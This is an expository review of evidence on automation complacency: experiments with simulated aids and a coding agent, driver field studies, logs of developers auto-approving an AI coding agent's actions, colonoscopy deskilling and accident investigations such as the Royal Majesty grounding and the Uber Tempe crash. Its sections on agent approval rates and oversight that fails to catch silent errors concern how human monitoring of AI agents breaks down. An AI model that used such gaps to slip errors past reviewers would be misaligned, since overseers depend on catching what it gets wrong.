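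Ordering students to verify, prompting them on screen and teaching them about the errors did not reduce errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The order and the prompt did not significantly reduce errors of commission either. But students who had been told about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, and these students did still follow more than two wrong instructions out of six. Even so, a short explanation is worthwhile if it reduces such errors by about a third.

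The experiment also compared 48 students working alone with the other 96, who worked in pairs and were both responsible for watching the gauges and map. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals, although a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events if each member had independently missed 1.85. The "co-pilots" also had a stack of multiplication problems to do, so they may have been busy, or each person may have relied on the other. Either way, adding a second signature to a form is unlikely to halve the errors by itself.

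Experiencing a failure seems to work better than hearing about one. Manzey and colleagues had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid called AFIRA gave a diagnosis, and the students could open various readings to check it before accepting it. Half of them saw AFIRA make a wrong diagnosis at the beginning. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

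Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure (4.5 percent) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it (20.4 percent). Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent for those who had not. Their trust in the aid gradually recovered after the failure, but they did not check less as their trust increased.

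The number of correct diagnoses students received before the final, wrong one did not significantly affect whether they accepted it. Six of the 44 students who had received five correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one, compared with five of the 44 who had received 20. The amount of checking also did not change significantly over the two hours. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues found that people opened fewer readings as time went on, but the ones they dropped were mostly useful rather than necessary. They continued to open more than 90 percent of the necessary readings, so counting only the total number of checks would have made them look complacent when they were not.

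Students could open a reading without taking it in. Of the 11 students in the later experiment who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings they needed, but five had opened them all. An employer who looked at the computer logs would have found that these five had done their checks. Yet when the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been, four of the five could not report them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when the actual flow was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway.

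Failures do not always make people more cautious. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people could choose whether to let an unreliable program sort letters from numbers. Students did not use the program less after it failed, and a third of the pilots in a follow-up kept using it the whole time it was failing. AFIRA's users had a clear way to check each diagnosis, which may be why an early failure changed what they did.

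### Supervising a coding agent

Someone who oversees an AI agent has to judge finished work, such as a hundred lines of code that looks sensible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked less as the system kept getting things right. One said that once it was clearly doing a good job, "then I become mindless." Others checked less because they were in a hurry or the task didn't matter much.

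The researchers then had 36 people who knew at least basic Python, a programming language, complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with an obvious fault that made the automatic tests fail in two others, and code with a silent error that passed the tests in the remaining two. In the instructions, the researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and that a pass did not mean the code met every requirement.

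One task was to add up what members of a club owed. The agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error, but a participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund for the same person and checking whether the total came to zero.

Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 65 of the 71, they checked the work beyond running the required tests, for example by reading the code, trying an example or asking the agent a question. If a fix counts as a detection, the identity from the voting experiment gives a checking rate of 92 percent and a success rate of 43 percent among those who checked. Reminding programmers to check would do little, because they already do. The Houston voters had the opposite problem, since few of them looked at their printout but most of those who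 looked found something wrong.

Many of the participants' checks could not have found the error. In 23 tasks, participants only reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In another five, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In 35 tasks, they produced evidence of the real error. They fixed the error in 26 of these, recognized it but failed to fix it in four, and did not see what the evidence meant in five. They made two more fixes without first producing such evidence, at least one of them by reading the code directly.

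Participants were rarely aware that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent error remained (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent error and left the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the task they got right. These ratings were useful for comparing one person's tasks but not different people, since some rated themselves as thorough whatever they did.

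People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the difference is presumably the time it took to fix the error, so it doesn't prove that slower checking is better. They spent 62 percent of the time not typing on the successful tasks, compared with 43 percent on the others, so a manager who judged reviewers by how much they typed would tend to favor the wrong ones. Fix rates rose from 17 percent for beginners to 57 percent for advanced programmers, but experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference.

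Participants did two rounds of three tasks each, and after the first round they saw how well their solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round (28 percent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 percent). This doesn't fit the simple account in which people check less as they get used to a machine. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they understood the results better, and their checks appeared to be better targeted.

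The feedback probably helped, but the experiment had no comparison group without feedback, and practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants may also have realized that the experiment was testing whether they noticed errors. One who had failed a task in the first round suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterward. An office worker whose AI system makes occasional mistakes is usually neither told promptly about the ones they missed nor given a reason to expect another within the hour.

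In the same experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50 percent) that came in the task right after an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9 percent). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful, but that the effect fades quickly once the agent gets something right.

This result would be important if it held up, but the second figure comes from only six people. It is also strangely low, because participants fixed 39 percent of silent errors that came before the obvious failure in the same round. If the extra care had simply worn off, the rate would probably have returned to about that level. The totals also differ slightly. The overall rate after a failure, 40 percent of 35 tasks, implies 14 fixes, but the two groups together made 13. With a group this small, one more fix would double the second figure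 to 18 percent.

Differences between tasks add to the uncertainty. Participants fixed 75 percent of the silent errors in the billing task but only 8 percent in a task about class schedules. The gap after a failure remained statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the task, but they still call the result suggestive. The result also conflicts with the life-support experiment, where the effect of one early failure lasted through 20 correct diagnoses. AFIRA's users knew exactly which readings would confirm a diagnosis, while the programmers had to work out for themselves what could be wrong, which may take more effort than people can sustain.

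### Judging answers from AI

People who ask an AI system a medical or factual question often cannot test the answer the way programmers can run code, and must look elsewhere to verify it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people with access to AI fact-checked medical questions significantly less and did worse. It also cites a finding by Si and colleagues that ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when its answer was wrong.

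*The Decision to Verify* describes two comparisons from 2025 in which people who used a language model were about as accurate on average as people who used a web search. This average can hide the pattern in Skitka's flight simulation, where the aid helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. To detect that pattern, researchers have to report people's accuracy separately for questions the model answered correctly and questions it got wrong.

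*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts experiments in which an AI gave wrong output by whether they measured skepticism, verification or reliance. Some measured only reliance, meaning whether people accepted the AI's answer, so it is unclear whether the people who accepted a wrong answer had checked it. These experiments include one on solving mazes and one that used questions from the American law school admission test.

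Explanations meant to help people check an AI's answers can lead them to miss errors instead. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI-generated answers. Some participants had only a PDF to consult, while others also had either an explanation from a language model or an aid called TopK, which provided supporting information without recommending a verdict. People relied on the AI more when they had the explanation and less when they had TopK. The explanation recommended a decision as well as giving information, and inappropriate reliance on it led people to miss errors. Participants did not say they trusted the explanation more than the other materials, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more when they had the explanation.

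Lower reliance is useful only if people reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. On longer answers, such as lists and summaries, participants with either aid were slightly less accurate than those with only the PDF. Pointing people to evidence is probably better than giving them a second opinion from a machine, but neither aid improved accuracy on every kind of answer.

Forcing people to think before they accept an answer has had more success. Dissanayake and colleagues describe "cognitive forcing" as getting people to engage with a problem before or while they receive help from AI, so that they have a view of their own to compare with it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which encouraging people to deliberate reduced their reliance on wrong advice. Questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer also helped them spot flawed claims,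 and links to sources helped them reject wrong answers. But people tend to prefer ordinary AI help to measures that make them deliberate, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might remove the feature that worked.

Making it more worthwhile to check answers also reduced reliance on wrong ones, as the cost-benefit account predicts. *Is That Clear?* reports that changing the task can change how much people rely on AI without changing how much they say they trust it. Surveys of trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

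### From two hours to several years

No experiment described here gave people months or years to get used to a system that performed well. In the life-support experiment, the longest run without an error was 20 diagnoses. By Laplace's rule, someone who had seen only correct outputs would estimate the chance of an error at one in seven after five outputs and one in 22 after 20. The clerk who needed 158 error-free checks before stopping would still have been checking at both points. The similar results after five and 20 diagnoses therefore don't rule out a decline in checking after several hundred.

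Experiments also need far more errors than most real machines make. If a program erred once in 1,000 outputs and a volunteer could examine 100 an hour, fewer than one in five two-hour sessions would contain an error, so researchers plant more. The flight aid was wrong on 12 of every 100 events, and the coding agent's first attempt was faulty in four of six tasks. Frequent errors give people a reason to keep checking, so detection rates in the laboratory may be higher than among people whose machines rarely fail.

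Other features of experiments could make detection rates too low. A student who misreads a gauge in a simulated cockpit endangers nobody, and a participant in the coding experiment admitted putting in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes." Professionals who can lose their license may try harder. It's hard to say which effect is larger, so a figure such as 39 percent isn't a reliable estimate of what staff in a workplace would catch.

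Short experiments are probably weakest at measuring the loss of skill. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues switched tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes and found no lasting harm when people took over again. Manzey and colleagues found a small effect. Students whose aid carried out the repairs for them did not improve at manual control as the other students did. Manzey and colleagues warn that a few hours in the laboratory may understate the effect over months and years.

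Laboratory experiments provide stronger evidence about what happens when people first use a machine than about what happens over the following years. Within an hour, and without a long record of success, people using a machine can miss many more errors than people who do the same work by hand. Studies of people at work are needed to show whether they get worse over the years. Short sessions are less of a drawback for studying voters, because a mock election can last as long as a real one.

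## Observations of drivers, doctors and software developers at work

Several research teams have followed drivers, software developers and doctors for weeks or months as they got used to an automated system. The researchers usually know what people did but not which errors they missed, because the researchers did not plant the errors themselves.

### Drivers in their first month

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, so the job becomes monitoring.

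The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars and filmed them driving for four weeks. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covers ten volunteers who drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel. At first, drivers were about as likely to do this with the system as without it. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

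*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added 19 drivers in two further groups and reanalyzed the original ten. Analysts reviewed the highway footage and noted when drivers were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects. The table gives the share of driving time each group spent on these activities.

| Group | Weeks 1–2, driving by hand | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving by hand | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
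|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The behavior of groups A and B looks like a typical case of complacency. In the first two weeks they did fewer distracting things with the automation on than when they drove by hand, as if they were monitoring it, but in the last two weeks they did more with it on. How often they did distracting things while driving by hand changed much less, so the increase wasn't just due to getting used to the car or forgetting the cameras.

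Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist in both halves of the month, roughly twice as much as when driving by hand. Its drivers had far more practice than the other groups, so they may have gone through the same change within a few days, rather than checking little from the start. A comparison of two-week blocks would not detect a change that early. In the footage analyzed from the first two weeks, group C's nine drivers used Pilot Assist for 18 hours, or two hours each, compared with about ten minutes per driver in group A and about 14 in group B. Even after four weeks, drivers in groups A and B had averaged less than 20 minutes each.

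Other explanations are possible. By the time group C drove the cars, Volvo had updated the software twice, and the researchers had started recruiting people by how many highway miles they drove. The researchers had also changed the training, which dealt mostly with the system's limitations for groups A and B but with its benefits for group C. Reagan and colleagues could not separate these influences.

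The small amount of driving also makes the figures for groups A and B less reliable. Group B's 24.7 percent comes from about nine minutes of distraction in about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist driving by the whole group, so one driver could have changed the figure noticeably. The increase in total distraction was statistically significant in group B but not in group A, although group A spent significantly more time eating, grooming and driving with both hands off the wheel.

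Drivers could also choose whether to use the system. If cautious drivers disliked it and switched it off, the later footage would come mostly from those who trusted it. Distraction per hour of automated driving could then rise without any driver becoming less careful. Reagan and colleagues thought this had probably exaggerated the increase in the original study.

### Other studies of drivers disagree

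The AAA Foundation (2023) also found that after six weeks of getting used to partial automation, drivers paid significantly less attention to driving when they used it, at least on less demanding roads.

The largest of these studies did not find the same problem. For its *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, NHTSA, the US highway safety regulator, lent cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022) summarize the results in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*. Drivers did something besides driving 60 percent of the time whether or not the automation was on, and spent no more time looking away from the road when it was. They also responded to requests to hold the wheel as quickly at the end of the four weeks as at the beginning. The 60 percent is so much higher than the Volvo study's figure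 that the researchers must have counted activities differently.

Stapel and colleagues had the best design for separating the effect of automation from that of habit. Ten Dutch drivers drove a Tesla or BMW by hand for a month, then drove the same car for two months with the automation available. Their head movements did not change over those two months, but this was a weak measure because a driver who glances down at a phone may hardly move their head. The researchers measured how much the head turned only because their software was right just 69 percent of the time when it used head position to work out where drivers were looking.

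Together, the studies show that some drivers become less attentive within weeks, but not that all do. A decline is easiest to see when drivers start out cautious and researchers film their hands and eyes.

### Learning what the alarm measures

Carmakers try to prevent inattention with alerts. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it showed a silent reminder on the screen. Drivers who ignored the reminder heard increasingly urgent sounds, and eventually the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

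Between the first and fourth weeks, silent reminders rose 26 percent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while alerts that escalated fell 64 percent, from 4.2 to 1.5. An observer who tracked only the escalated alerts would have thought the drivers were becoming more attentive.

The video, however, showed that in the seconds around the silent reminders, the share of time that drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. They also looked away from the road more, and took their hands off again about a second sooner once a reminder ended. They had learned how long they could ignore the reminders and how little they had to do to stop them, which was sometimes just nudging the wheel with a knee.

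The alerts changed what drivers did, but drivers learned to move the wheel, which is only loosely related to watching the road. About half of the reminders appeared when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. An employer who requires staff to click "reviewed" on every document similarly risks training them to click without reviewing.

The study has clear limits. Mueller and colleagues did not compare Autopilot with driving by hand, and they examined attention only around the alerts, not over whole trips. One driver was responsible for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The participants were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot.

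None of these studies counted missed hazards. Looking at a phone for five seconds usually does no harm because nothing happens on the road in that time, but it can be disastrous, as it was when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Distraction is a reasonable proxy for infrequent checking, but it doesn't show what share of hazards people notice.

### Developers who stop approving each step

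Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default it asks for permission before each action, but developers who find this tedious can turn on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own logs to study how people's oversight of an AI agent changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the share of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next) that people interrupted rose from 5 percent at about ten sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users.

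Developers may be checking less as they come to trust the agent. Anthropic favors another interpretation, in which they stop approving every step but watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong. This could be an improvement if they had been approving requests by reflex and now spend that time reviewing the finished code.

The rise in interruptions seems to support the second reading, but interruptions would probably rise anyway. A developer who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but with automatic approval on, they can only stop it by interrupting. Some interruptions may therefore replace refusals, and others may have nothing to do with errors, such as when a developer remembers an instruction they forgot to give.

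It is also uncertain whether individual developers changed their behavior. The analysis of automatic approval, which Anthropic published in February 2026, covered people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions in those five months, a user had to start about five a day, including weekends. Such heavy users may have liked automatic approval from the beginning, while more cautious people used the agent less and never reached 750 sessions. Tracking the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the increase came from changes in behavior. Even then, some might have just found the setting they had wanted all along, as Anthropic acknowledges.

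The agent also worked for longer without stopping. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Most turns were still short, with a median of about 45 seconds.

### Why logs can't settle it

Approval rates are also an ambiguous measure of checking, even if they look more direct, because they don't record whether people read the requests they approved. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports that users in Anthropic's data approved 97 percent of individual requests. It calls the confirmation prompts rubber stamps. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate at 93 percent, though the two figures may measure different things.

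Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. One reviewer refuses exactly those 30. Another refuses 30 at random and stops only about one harmful request. Their logs have the same totals, with an approval rate of 97 percent, but the first reviewer's detection rate is 100 percent and the second's is about 3 percent.

To learn whether developers lose anything when they stop approving each step, someone has to find out which requests were harmful. A company could have experts re-examine a random sample of sessions, with and without automatic approval, and count the errors that users let through. It would need to compare similar tasks, because developers presumably use automatic approval more for less important work. If users missed the same number of errors in both kinds of session, approving each step would not have helped.

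Anthropic argues that its models can handle more freedom than people give them. It sells those models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. If it is right, though, developers can safely check somewhat less.

Counting how much AI-written code people read before release would help, though the count is becoming harder to interpret. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes verification shifting from people to evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests and screenshots. In one product, a second AI agent reviews the riskier actions and gives final approval. Human review could therefore fall while total checking rises. Whether that is safe depends on what the automatic checks miss. In the laboratory experiment with a coding agent, the silent errors were the ones that passed the tests.

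### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Colonoscopy data include a measure of what people found, which the studies of drivers and developers lack. Hospitals record the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma, or precancerous growth. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent that Gan and Gan cite comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers compared the three months before four Polish centers introduced AI with the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before and 145 of 648 after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. The 95 percent confidence interval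 for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the researchers still found a fall after adjusting for other factors they had measured.

If AI caused the fall, its effect on the doctors carried over from examinations with AI to those without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marker may search less actively when the AI is off. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of knowledge, and might be easier to reverse.

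The Polish study was observational, so the fall in detection may have other causes. Detection may have been falling already, or may vary with the season. If doctors tended to use the new AI on patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex would not fully remove that problem.

Pedersen and colleagues ran a trial in Norway in which the same 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies, many more than the Polish study. They measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of five millimeters or more, as Norway's national registry does, instead of waiting for laboratory tests to identify adenomas.

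Six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterward. For seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

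The two studies can both be right. In Poland, doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas in Norway they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors no longer have the AI. If so, a hospital that gave up its system would see the harm fade, but one that used AI every day could still be affected if it lost the system for an afternoon.

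The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error was wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors had gained nothing measurable from using the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors did gain from it, but their first and last phases were about 17 months apart, and any improvement from practice over that time could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

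Other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although ordinary learning could again have hidden a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

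The colonoscopy findings so far are a warning, but they don't establish an effect. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to use AI on most of their patients or on none, and regularly compare how well the two groups perform without it.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airports already use planted errors, the remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose for AI agents, to keep baggage screeners attentive and measure what they miss. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it press a button and learn that it was a test, or get a message about the miss if they clear the bag.

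Suppose the software adds a threat to one bag in 100, and a screener catches 80 of the first 100 planted threats. Managers can then estimate the screener's detection rate for planted threats at 80 percent, give or take about eight points. That estimate takes 10,000 bags, so the method measures a screener's work better over months than over one shift.

The best evidence for the idea comes from the laboratory. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* that people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones. The practice made people more willing to call something a target, not better at distinguishing targets from other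 objects, so at an airport it would lead to more false alarms and more bags to open by hand.

It is harder to show that planted images help screeners catch real weapons. Real bombs are far too rare for researchers to compare detection with and without the software. Screeners' scores on the planted images can improve because they have learned to recognize the pictures in the software's library, much as the Tesla drivers figured out what the steering sensor responded to. Inspectors who try to carry disguised test weapons through a checkpoint provide a more independent check, but they can't do it thousands of times a day.

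Election officials have less freedom to plant errors than airport security does. Airports can show screeners a false image of a gun and then remove it without affecting the passenger's bag, but election officials can't alter real voters' ballots to see who notices.

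## Accident investigations and court cases

Accident investigators and judges study real errors rather than ones planted for an experiment. They start from a wreck or a disputed conviction and work backward, often with instrument logs, video and testimony about what each person could see at the time. Their records are useful for learning who could have caught an error, but they are a poor guide to how often people miss errors.

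### The cruise ship Royal Majesty

On the night of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a sandbank about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in clear weather and was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traced the error to an antenna cable.

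Less than an hour out of port, the cable came loose from the GPS antenna. The receiver lost the satellites and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The estimate made no correction for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest at an average of about half a knot. The map on the bridge kept showing the ship on course. The cable failed for good at about 1:12 p.m. on June 9 and the ship struck at 10:25 the next evening, so the error lasted a little over 33 hours. (The NTSB's figure of "more than 34 hours" fits the whole voyage better.)

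The equipment could have caught the error at once. The GPS receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The receiver also chirped for one second and displayed DR and SOL, for dead reckoning and a missing satellite solution, on a small screen in the chart room behind the main console. It had a switch for a louder external alarm, which the installer never connected.

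The autopilot had its own alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 meters from the autopilot's dead-reckoning position. Once the GPS receiver was using dead reckoning too, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed data, so they had the same errors and agreed all the way to the sandbank.

The officers had learned to rely on this alarm because when the GPS signal had dropped out before, the map had jumped around and the alarm had usually sounded. They had reason to think a GPS failure would be obvious, because every failure they had noticed had been obvious.

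Every hour the officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. If these plots count as checks, the officers made every required check, but none could have revealed an error in the GPS position. Bainbridge's warning that people can copy down readings without taking them in also applies, since the officers copied the coordinates from the screen that showed DR and SOL.

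A second receiver, the Loran-C, calculated the position from radio stations on land and was correct when the ship ran aground. Officers could read it while they worked on the chart, so comparing the two receivers would have taken perhaps a minute. The second officer said it was not his practice to do so. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found their positions about a mile apart, but by then the ship was probably more than ten miles off course. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking, so people's accounts of their own checking are weak evidence, even in formal testimony.

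The depth sounder's alarm was normally set to go off when there were less than three meters of water under the keel, but someone had left it at the harbor setting of zero. At the normal setting, it might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

During the last four hours, the officers also had evidence from outside the ship.

| Time on June 10 | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 to 7:20 p.m. | Radar showed a buoy where the chief officer expected the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | He assumed it was that buoy, though glare kept him from seeing it. It probably marked a wreck 15 miles away |
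| About 8:30 p.m. | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers, which ships in the lanes don't normally see |
| 8:42 p.m. | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position far west of the lanes | Investigators could not establish whether the second officer heard the call |
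| About 9:45 and 10 p.m. | The next buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the master he had seen it |
| Shortly after 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |

The second officer later said that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the missing buoy. This was automation bias, because he followed the GPS despite contrary evidence. The failure to compare the two receivers looks more like complacency. The master repeatedly visited or telephoned the bridge to ask about the buoys, but he relied on his officers' word and the same map.

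The NTSB suggested that after about three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have thought it unnecessary to compare positions from two sources. The crew's checking may well have declined, but there is no record of how often officers compared positions when the ship entered service in 1992. The explanation fits the second officer poorly, because he had joined the ship less than six weeks before the grounding and had never worked with such a system. His checking was probably low from the start, perhaps because he copied his colleagues.

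The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act on the evidence. It also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and had suggested automating the oversight as the next stage of development.

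### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) drew on the car's data and video of the operator, so investigators could compare what the system detected with where the operator was looking.

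The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would enter the car's lane. It recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and it did not alert the operator until that second had passed.

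The operator therefore had to see the pedestrian for herself. She had put her phone at the bottom of the center console and was streaming a television show. She looked down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes before impact she looked down 23 times, the last time from about six seconds before impact until one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

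About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. She could evidently respond quickly to a failure that came with an alarm. The failure to recognize a pedestrian came with no useful alarm, much like the loss of GPS on the Royal Majesty.

The show started streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her distraction can't be explained only by attention fading during the trip, as it did for the volunteers who watched Mackworth's clock. It might have developed over the previous months, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Video of the earlier trips could have shown whether this happened, but the NTSB's published analysis of her gaze covers only the last trip.

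Uber could have been checking that video all along. Managers said they made random spot-checks, but these were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone had broken the rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators violating its phone policy. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

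Uber recorded a spot-check only if it found a violation, so nobody can say how common phone use was among operators. The same number of recorded violations would mean that nearly all the operators checked were using their phones if managers checked 20, but only about one in 14 if they checked 250.

Until the fall of 2017, a second person rode in each car to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one operator, so Uber could run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the operator's workload and removed a layer of safety. In Skitka's flight simulation, pairs did not catch significantly more events than individuals, so a second person might not have seen the pedestrian in time either, but would almost certainly have noticed the operator watching the television show.

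Uber had also turned off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency." It listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and its lack of adequate measures against complacency among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing that December, each car had two people and a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

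### Horizon and the British Post Office

In the Post Office scandal, subpostmasters who used the Horizon accounting system noticed its errors, but the organizations that could have investigated insisted that it worked.

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices in Britain. Around 2000, the Post Office moved their accounts onto Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu ran. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the difference was a shortfall. If a software error recorded a £2,000 cash deposit twice, Horizon's figure would be £2,000 too high, and the subpostmaster would seem to have lost or taken that amount. Recounting the cash could not show that Horizon's figure was wrong.

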